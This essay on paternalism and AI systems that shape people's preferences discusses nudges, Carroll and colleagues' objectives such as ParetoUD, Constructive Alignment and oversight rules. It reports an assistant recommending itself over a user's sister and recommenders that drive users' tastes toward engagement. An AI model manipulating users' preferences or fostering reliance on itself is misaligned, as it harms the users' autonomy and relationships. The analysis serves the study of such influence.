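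The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges are too weak. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people make such predictable mistakes that the law should sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes, provided that the law helps them achieve their own ends and does more good than harm. She thinks that leaving people free to undermine those ends is a poor way to respect them.

Conly's argument relies on people's own ends, so it doesn't justify replacing them through redirection, even though it gives little weight to leaving people alone. A ban also has an advantage over redirection, because people still want what it forbids and can contest it. If the government closed a dangerous mountain path, Ann would still want to climb it, and she could complain, vote against the government or show that the path was safe. If the government made her lose interest in climbing, she wouldn't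 object.

### The person inside

To know that a nudge or a ban serves someone's own ends, we have to know what those ends are. We can't infer them directly from people's choices, because the case for paternalism is that people often choose badly. Economists therefore try to work out what someone would choose with full information and no biases, and treat this as her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this implies a picture of each person as a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell.

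Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, applies the objection to an example of Sunstein's. Thomas is deciding whether to have an operation. He will want it if his doctor stresses what he might lose by refusing it, but not if the doctor stresses what he might lose by having it. Thomas's judgement about what is good for him depends on how the doctor presents the facts, so the doctor can't use that judgement to decide how to present them. Correcting Thomas's errors may not help, since he isn't obviously making one in either case.

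Sugden also doubts that many people want help against their own weaknesses. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden replies that this sets a very low bar, and that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He suggests looking instead at how many people choose to restrict themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This is better evidence than agreement with a vague statement, but it isn't decisive, because many of the firm's users may have had no problem, and some who did may have been unable to press the button.

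Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2019) that inconsistent preferences aren't necessarily irrational, and that a paternalist would need far more knowledge than anyone has. The paternalist would have to know how strong each bias is, how people already compensate for it, and how it interacts with their other biases. Suppose a man smokes partly because he cares too little about his future, but overestimates the danger and so smokes less than he otherwise would. If a campaign corrects only his estimate, he may smoke more.

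A system with years of data could solve some of these problems, for example by measuring how a man's smoking responds to different warnings. But if Ann prefers the sea when she has just seen a beach and the mountains when she has just seen a peak, more data would only let the system measure the inconsistency more exactly, not determine which preference is really hers.

Defenders of purified preferences have replied that their view doesn't require a rational agent inside each person. *The econ within or the econ above* relies on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes should fit together. That may settle easy cases, such as that of Edna, who thinks joining the pension scheme is a good idea but hasn't joined. It helps less when someone's attitudes could be made to fit together in several ways. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives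 up true preferences as a standard and defends some paternalistic nudges on other grounds. This seems more honest, but a paternalist who takes this approach can no longer claim to be merely giving people what they really want.

People can also disagree about what counts as a bias. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but refuses because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. Some theorists would call that irrational and correct for it, while others would leave it alone. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality, because people should be free to differ about rationality as they do about other things.

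### When the nudge changes the judge

Thaler and Sunstein hold that a good nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is easy to apply to Edna, who wanted a pension beforehand and was glad of it afterwards. It also works for someone who wants to stop smoking and does so because of the pictures on the packet.

The standard is less useful when the nudge itself creates the preference. Sunstein imagines that Mary would prefer a cheap health plan with limited cover if her employer enrolled her in it, but would prefer an expensive plan with better cover if her employer enrolled her in that instead. Her employer could cite her approval in either case. Sunstein accepts that the standard then gives no unique answer, and that we must ask directly which plan is better for her welfare. He adds that the standard still rules out nudging her into a plan she would hate.

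Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. The problem is more serious for redirection than they suggest. If a system can change people thoroughly enough, they won't hate the result, so the "as judged by themselves" standard rules out very little. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston loves Big Brother.

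One remedy is to ask people both before and after. Pettigrew explains why this can fail with the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. The Happy Parent now prefers to remain child-free but would love being a parent. The Unhappy Parent slightly prefers to be a parent, both before and after adopting, but adopting would make him value his life much less. The table gives Pettigrew's numbers. Its weighted rows give three quarters of the weight to the present self and one quarter to the future self, as in Pettigrew's account of how to choose for one's changing selves.

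| Case | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, weighted | 12 | 38 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent, weighted | 120 | 99 |

(Someone who stays child-free keeps his old values, so that column's weighted figure is the same as before.)

If the government nudged the Unhappy Parent to adopt, he would approve beforehand and afterwards, but he would be far worse off. The weighted figures correctly count against this nudge, because 99 is less than 120. But they count in favour of nudging the Happy Parent into adopting a child he doesn't want, because 38 is more than 12. To reverse that result, his present self would need about 97 per cent of the weight.

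Pettigrew accepts this, but only if the weights are the person's own. The government would have to know how much he cares about his future self, or have strong evidence of how he would decide if he thought about it. If it has neither, Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him toward new ends. The loss of autonomy is hard to establish, because the person may endorse his new ends afterwards, but a government that shapes its citizens' ends has too much power. Pettigrew suggests the same may be true of any actor with great power over someone's life, which would include a company whose software chooses what Ann reads every day.

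### Nudges that keep trying

A cafeteria puts the salad in the same place for everyone, but software can arrange choices differently for each person. Yeung (2016) calls this a "hypernudge". According to *Hypernudge*, such techniques find correlations in data that nobody could otherwise observe, and use them to shape the information people see and steer their attention and decisions toward what the designer prefers.

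Personalisation could improve paternalism by fitting it to each person's goals. A cafeteria that displays salad prominently steers every diner toward it, including one who is trying to gain weight, whereas software could steer that diner differently. But everyone in the cafeteria can see where the salad is, so people can discuss it and complain. Sunstein says that officials who change a default should tell the public, which is easy when there is one default. If each person sees a different page, and the page changes daily, even a company that wanted to disclose its steering would struggle to explain it in a way that meant anything to an individual user.

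Scale matters because it gives the adviser more power. If Leo tries to make Ann love the sea, her climbing friends may talk her out of it. If one system advises Ann and all her friends, they may all have come to like the sea by the time she asks them. Such a system can also repeat across millions of people a mistake that a travel agent would make about one customer.

Continuous adjustment may make the most difference. Nudges are supposed to be easy to resist, and a person can resist a nudge towards salad by walking past it. But a system that learns from her refusal will try something else the next day. Suppose that each day it has a 5 per cent chance of getting Ann to book the sea, whatever happened before. The chance that she holds out for 60 days is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. Each nudge would be easy to resist, and so would meet Thaler and Sunstein's definition, but Ann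 could not easily avoid booking the sea eventually.

### Assistants that know what is good for you

Developers of AI assistants now worry explicitly about paternalism. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification for a "non-paternalistically helpful" model, which should point out risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice. The reasons given include all three standard objections to paternalism. Assuming that people can't handle help is "usually mistaken", as Mill might have said, and "disrespectful", and overriding them "usurps" a choice that isn't the model's to make.

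This is close to soft paternalism, and it is a good rule about decisions. But an assistant can respect every choice Ann makes while changing the wants behind them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a simulated user who felt unheard because a sister had responded to stress at work with unsolicited advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash first distinguished its own responses from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It left the user free to ring the sister but recommended itself as a substitute. Because the user was simulated, we can't tell whether a real person would have rung her less.

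Other assistants act before anyone asks. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour and acts on what it infers. The paper recognises that this could become paternalistic, and warns that AI systems often present subjective judgements as authoritative. If Ann reads "You avoid the sea because you fear change", she may mistake a guess for a fact. The paper suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. This would help Ann prevent an unwanted action, but it might do less to correct what she now believes about herself.

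Many users ask for such guidance. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues describe users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards. This may not be paternalism by Gerald Dworkin's conditions, because the users wanted the advice. But someone who asks whether she spends too much on holidays may not have agreed to have her view of what money is for changed.

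### The charge of neglect

An assistant that never interferes can also fail people. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If it gives her whatever she asks for, it respects what she wants when she is hungry but ignores the plan she made. Giving way is also convenient for a company, which avoids arguments with its customers and can call this respect for their autonomy.

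*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that overriding what a user wants undermines autonomy and trust, while complying uncritically neglects a duty of care. It focuses on people who compare themselves with others, blame their distress on something they lack, and look for confirmation that getting it would help. Suppose a man says that all his friends have bought houses, that he can't be happy until he does too, and that he wants help applying for a loan he can't afford. An assistant could fill in the form, refuse, or gradually make him content to rent. *Adaptive Capitulation* says that existing approaches treat this as a choice between safety and autonomy, and leave the strategies in between largely unspecified.

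A good friend might ask what he hopes the house will change, tell him what the repayments would be, and say she thinks it is a bad idea. If he still wanted the loan, she could decline to help with the form without pretending it was broken. She might change his mind this way, but he would know she was trying to. The duty of care therefore gives an assistant good reason to disagree with people and sometimes to refuse them, but that is far from a reason to secretly change what they want.

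Anna, who is depressed and wants only to lie in bed, is a harder case. An assistant that deferred to her would order her meals and dim the lights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that, since we know we are prone to depression, we would all agree to at least short-term interventions to prevent suicide, check for depression and try to cure it. A similar argument might justify pressing Anna to accept treatment, even though she doesn't want it now and it would change what she wants. But a treatment that works restores her ability to want things without determining what she wants. She will probably then have more unsatisfied wants than she had in bed.

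## Can a system serve people whose preferences it cannot help influencing?

An assistant that only ordered Anna's meals and dimmed her lights would still affect what she wants, because people get used to being looked after. Its builders cannot promise to leave her preferences alone, so they have to decide which of her changing preferences it should serve.

Scoring each moment by a person's outlook at that moment, or every moment by her final outlook, can reward a system for making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare six other objectives. None works in every case, and the most obvious one fails unexpectedly.

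### The man who wanted to be a poet

The obvious remedy is to score everything by the outlook the person starts with, θ₀:

U_I = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

As before, R_θ gives the values of someone with outlook θ. Later changes in her outlook can't affect this objective's scores, so a system seems to have nothing to gain from causing them.

Carroll and colleagues answer with an example they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. Suppose that Derek now values each month as a poet at 10 and each month of his present life at 0, but that after a month of poetry he values each further month at −10. (Carroll and colleagues supply the −10, and the other numbers are only for illustration.)

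| Ten months, scored by | Leave Derek alone | Make him a poet |
|---|---|---|
| His original outlook | 0 | 100 |
| His outlook at the time | 0 | 10 − 90 = −80 |

A system that serves Derek's original preferences will therefore make him a poet and keep him one, even though this life makes him lose his longing to write and come to find writing unbearable. This change adds nothing to the score and is only a side effect of the life that scores best. His misery doesn't lower the score either. If he came to value each month of poetry at −1,000, the score would still be 100.

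Derek never expected poetry to make him happy, so one could say he is entitled to choose a vocation that makes him unhappy. That would be a good reason to help him start, but a much worse reason to keep pushing him after he has tried it and wants to stop.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can also keep those preferences from changing. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he gets the system and later loses interest, the system will try to draw him back to conspiracy theories. Asking him about his preferences again every year wouldn't help much, because by then the system would have restored the old ones. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only serving finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot partner that served the player's initial preferences would block the way to the onions, even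 when picking one up would raise the team's score.

### Other outlooks to serve

A person's outlook would change even without the system, so a designer could score each step by the outlook she would probably have had by then:

U_N = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here P(θₜ = θ | inaction) is the probability that she would have outlook θ at step *t* if the system did nothing. Say Ann's knees are failing, and there is a 70 per cent chance she would come to love the sea by next summer if the system did nothing. If the sea is worth 10 to her when she loves it and 4 when she doesn't, a seaside holiday next summer counts as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

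This lets the system keep up with changes it did not influence. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without encouragement, so the system still makes him a poet. It also rules out helping people to want better things than they would have wanted alone. A therapy chatbot, for example, would have to judge its work by the outlook its user would have had without therapy.

Another objective forbids influence outright. The system maximises real-time satisfaction, but its policy π must leave the person's outlook to develop exactly as it would have done anyway:

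maximise Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

This protects both Derek and Bob. But an outlook includes beliefs, so the system couldn't even warn Ann about rain in the mountains if the warning would change what she believes. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

A one-step system does whatever scores best by the person's present outlook and ignores everything after that:

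at each step, maximise R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This spares Bob, but as with clickbait, the system will still change people when doing so brings an immediate gain. It makes Derek a poet because his first month of poetry is worth 10 to him. It lets him stop when he hates it, and if his ambition then returns, it starts him again. Such a system would also be a poor language tutor, since learning irregular verbs is seldom the most enjoyable thing to do next.

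The designer could instead choose one privileged outlook, θ*, and score everything by that:

U_P = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This would be ideal if we knew which outlook was right. Bob's original outlook seems to be the right one for him, but for Diana, whose AI trainer gets her to exercise, it may be the energetic one she acquires. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no formula that uses only the numbers can choose the earlier outlook for him and the later one for her. To make that choice, someone has to judge the merits of conspiracy theories and exercise.

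Yudkowsky has proposed guiding systems by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But we can't ask these hypothetical people what they want, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that we could infer it from the biased answers of actual people. Even if we chose the right outlook to satisfy, the person might not keep it. If we chose Derek's ambition, for example, satisfying it would make him lose it.

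### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between outlooks by consulting all of them. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if it is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every outlook the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score for policy π when someone with outlook θ scores every step. The system may change people, but only through a policy that no one they might become would consider worse than the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by the standards of one outlook and at least as good by the standards of all the others.

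Inaction always passes this test, and it is often the only policy that does. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob objects. Urging Diana to exercise fails because tired Diana objects, although many people hire trainers for exactly this purpose. A policy fails if the person would object to it under any reachable outlook, so a more persuasive system, which can bring about more outlooks, may be allowed to do less. For example, an assistant might be able to help smokers quit, but also be able to convince them that smoking is the point of life. Even if it would never convince them of this, it could not help them quit, because they would object if they were convinced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes, we should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about a news feed, but it would also deny Diana help with exercising.

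ParetoUD can also permit too much. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which he rates at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so if the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. By his original standards, this is worth 0. By his new standards it is worth −5, because he is still one unit short and now worries about it, but drinking only one would be even worse. Drinking two is therefore better than drinking one by both sets of standards, and ParetoUD allows the change. Yet Charlie now rates his days at −5 instead of −1. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD harms none of a person's selves, but it compares only what each self gets and leaves out what it is like to be that self.

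The table gives their results for people who start with their original outlooks. When several choices tie under an objective, the table shows the worst one. It omits the privileged outlook because the result depends on which outlook the designer chooses.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Website reader | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | leave alone | make a poet | clickbait | make anxious |
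| Preferences without the system | leave alone | make a poet | clickbait | make anxious |
| No influence allowed | leave alone | leave alone | honest news | leave alone |
| One step | leave alone | make a poet | clickbait | make very anxious |
| ParetoUD | leave alone | leave alone | honest news | make anxious |

The website example also depends on what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If a company instead treated its current clickbait feed as inaction, ParetoUD would be much less demanding.

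### A ceiling and a budget

People manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Perhaps systems could too, if they kept their influence within limits. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a system that tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to constraints on how it may change her. One constraint compares her expected outlook at each step with what it would have been under some baseline:

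Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | baseline])

Here *d* is a measure of the distance between two outlooks. The gap may never exceed a ceiling, δ_max, and the gaps at all the steps together may not exceed a budget, B:

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every *t*, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

*Constructive Alignment* describes the ceiling as a limit on how fast a person may change, but its formula limits how far she may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there. The formula is therefore better at catching slow manipulators. Suppose Leo's software makes Ann fonder of the sea by 0.1 a week on a ten-point scale, and she wouldn't have changed without it. Let the ceiling be 1 and the budget 20. She reaches the ceiling in week 10, when the weekly gaps add up to 5.5. If the software then just keeps her there, it uses another 1 of the budget each week and exceeds it in week 25. A limit on weekly change alone would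 have let the software continue for years.

But a teacher might make a pupil fonder of mathematics at the same rate, and that change would also exceed the budget in week 25. It would do so because it lasts, whereas a passing craze might have stayed within the budget. A good therapist would do even worse by this measure, because the changes therapy brings can be both large and quick. After a month of treatment, someone who has been too frightened to leave home for a year may want to see his friends.

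*Constructive Alignment* proposes choosing a suitable baseline. It concedes that comparing people with how they would have been without any intervention is inadequate in cases such as addiction. If the baseline is an ordinary therapist or tutor, an ordinary amount of help uses none of the budget, though an exceptional teacher might still exceed it. But Leo's company could likewise choose a human travel agent on commission as its baseline, and software exactly as manipulative as Leo would then have a gap of zero. The limits are therefore useful only if the choice of baseline has already settled which influences are acceptable.

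Using expected outlooks also leaves a loophole, because a system that tossed a coin to decide whether to make Ann adore the sea or loathe it could leave her expected outlook unchanged. Carroll and colleagues' ban on influence would rule this out, because it compares the probabilities of all her possible outlooks rather than an average.

*Constructive Alignment* adds other constraints. The system shouldn't create conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate, and at the end she should endorse what happened. Leo's pictures of beaches could meet all of these constraints. They show Ann nothing false, and if they work well enough, she will be glad of the result and feel no conflict about it. Only the limit on influence would rule out what Leo does, and it would rule out what the teacher does too.

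### Trials on simulated users

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues tried penalising a recommender for changing users' preferences. They trained a model on records of simulated users' choices to predict how those users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They considered two standards of harmless change. One was no change at all, which they called very crude. The other was the change that would occur if the recommender chose items at random, which they treated as an approximation to having no recommender.

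The penalty depended on how much more people valued the recommendations with their changed tastes than they would have with the harmless tastes. If Ann rated a film about the sea 9 after months of recommendations, but would have rated it 4 after a random feed, the film would add 5 to the penalty.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the simulated users' preferences to a single point. One trained only for immediate engagement also concentrated them, but less. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender still produced engagement. The predictions were almost as accurate as if the researchers had known the true rules by which tastes changed.

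These results showed that a designer could forecast such shifts and train a recommender to avoid them, at least when people behaved as the simulation assumed. They gave little evidence that the penalty would protect real users. The penalised recommender did best on a measure it had been trained to do well on, and a random feed is an odd model of how preferences develop naturally, since people don't choose songs at random. Ashton and Franklin called the idea promising but thought its execution lacking, because it penalised changes that users would welcome.

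Later experiments found problems with other remedies. Filtering the training data of Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking model only made the model subtler. Tomašev and colleagues simulated whole populations whose assistants pulled them towards a record of their past values. A pull of fixed strength could leave individuals and groups with outdated values when circumstances changed, though a more adaptive assistant might avoid this. In their model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so a user and her assistant can both become outdated while their agreement keeps her using it. The 2022 penalty had a similar weakness if it judged changes against the user's initial preferences, because it would discourage the recommender from helping her adapt.

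### Asking people how they may be changed

Charlie might have objected to becoming anxious, but the model gave him no way to express this. His outlook could rate drinking two units of water, but not acquiring the worry that made him do it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each outlook judge changes of outlook as well. One could write this as

R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′)

where θ′ is the outlook the person would have next. If Charlie rated becoming anxious at −20, a gain of 1 a day for ten days wouldn't make up for it, and ParetoUD would no longer allow the change.

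A system based on such preferences would have to ask Ann which tastes she would like to have in future and which ways of acquiring them she would accept. It wouldn't be enough to ask whether she is happy with her tastes. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, but Ashton and Franklin point out that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to lose it. They add that a system can also wrong people by denying them a change they want.

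This distinguishes the teacher from Leo without assigning a number to either. A pupil who wants to enjoy mathematics can authorise a large and lasting change, and Ann can refuse a small one. But it doesn't help with a child too young to have a view, or with a patient whose illness makes him refuse treatment.

The system could also influence the answers. Ashton and Franklin think that preferences about preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. The two leave open how easily a recommender could shift these higher-level preferences. If it can, the designer again has to choose between objectives. Using Ann's first answers could lock her into rules she has outgrown, while using her latest answers would reward a system for making her more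 permissive. The designer could also try to estimate what she would have said without the system, but couldn't ask that version of her.

Having someone outside the company ask the questions, and keeping the answers out of the system's score, may help. But when Ann becomes more permissive, the system can do more, which could still raise its score. A sudden change in her answers should therefore lead to a pause and a conversation with her before the system gets any new powers.

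### Rules for the people who run the system

No objective separates good influence from bad on its own, so much depends on the rules around the system. Five kinds of rule address different complaints.

| Rule | Complaint it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ann didn't know anyone was influencing her | She may be unable to resist |
| Opt-in | Nobody asked her | Other people may lose by her agreement |
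| Keeping the original option open | The company took away what she wanted, then the wanting | She may stop considering it |
| Reversal | A mistake would be permanent | She may not want to go back |
| Outside audit | Only the company knows what it has done, and her approval proves little | An auditor can't consent for her |

A company could tell Ann that it is trying to interest her in the sea and earns more if it succeeds, without explaining every picture. This answers the objection that the influence is hidden, but Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works, as when Ann can't help being pleased by flattery she sees through.

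Asking people to opt in addresses most of the complaint about paternalism, as long as the rest of the service works as well for those who refuse. If Ann has to accept the programme to book any holiday, opting in is no different from accepting terms of service, except that the request is more prominent.

Keeping the original option open would mean showing the mountain hotels as prominently and at the same price as before. This protects Ann's choice and gives the company less reason to redirect her, since it can't save money by dropping the mountain hotels. *Constructive Alignment* supports a similar rule on other grounds. The less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve their options and their ability to change their mind. The rule is least useful for settling conflicts over scarce goods. If one family gives up a flat and another moves in, nobody can keep the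 flat available in case the first family wants it back.

The company could easily restore last year's recommendations, but Ann might find them dull because her tastes have changed. A reset would still help someone who felt that a feed had changed her tastes in ways she didn't want. It would also address the fear of being locked in better than an annual survey would, if it gave her a few months of different recommendations before she had to decide.

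An auditor could use forecasts like those from 2022 to check a new recommender before its release, then compare its users with a randomly chosen group who kept the old one. The auditor should look at individual changes as well as the average, because the average can hide a system that pushes people in opposite directions. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes what an algorithm chooses from how designers present it. An audit has to cover both, because otherwise a company could move flattery from its recommendations into the page design.

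These five requirements would be excessive for an app that only reports the weather. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems right. An AI companion that someone talks to every evening for years should have to meet all five.
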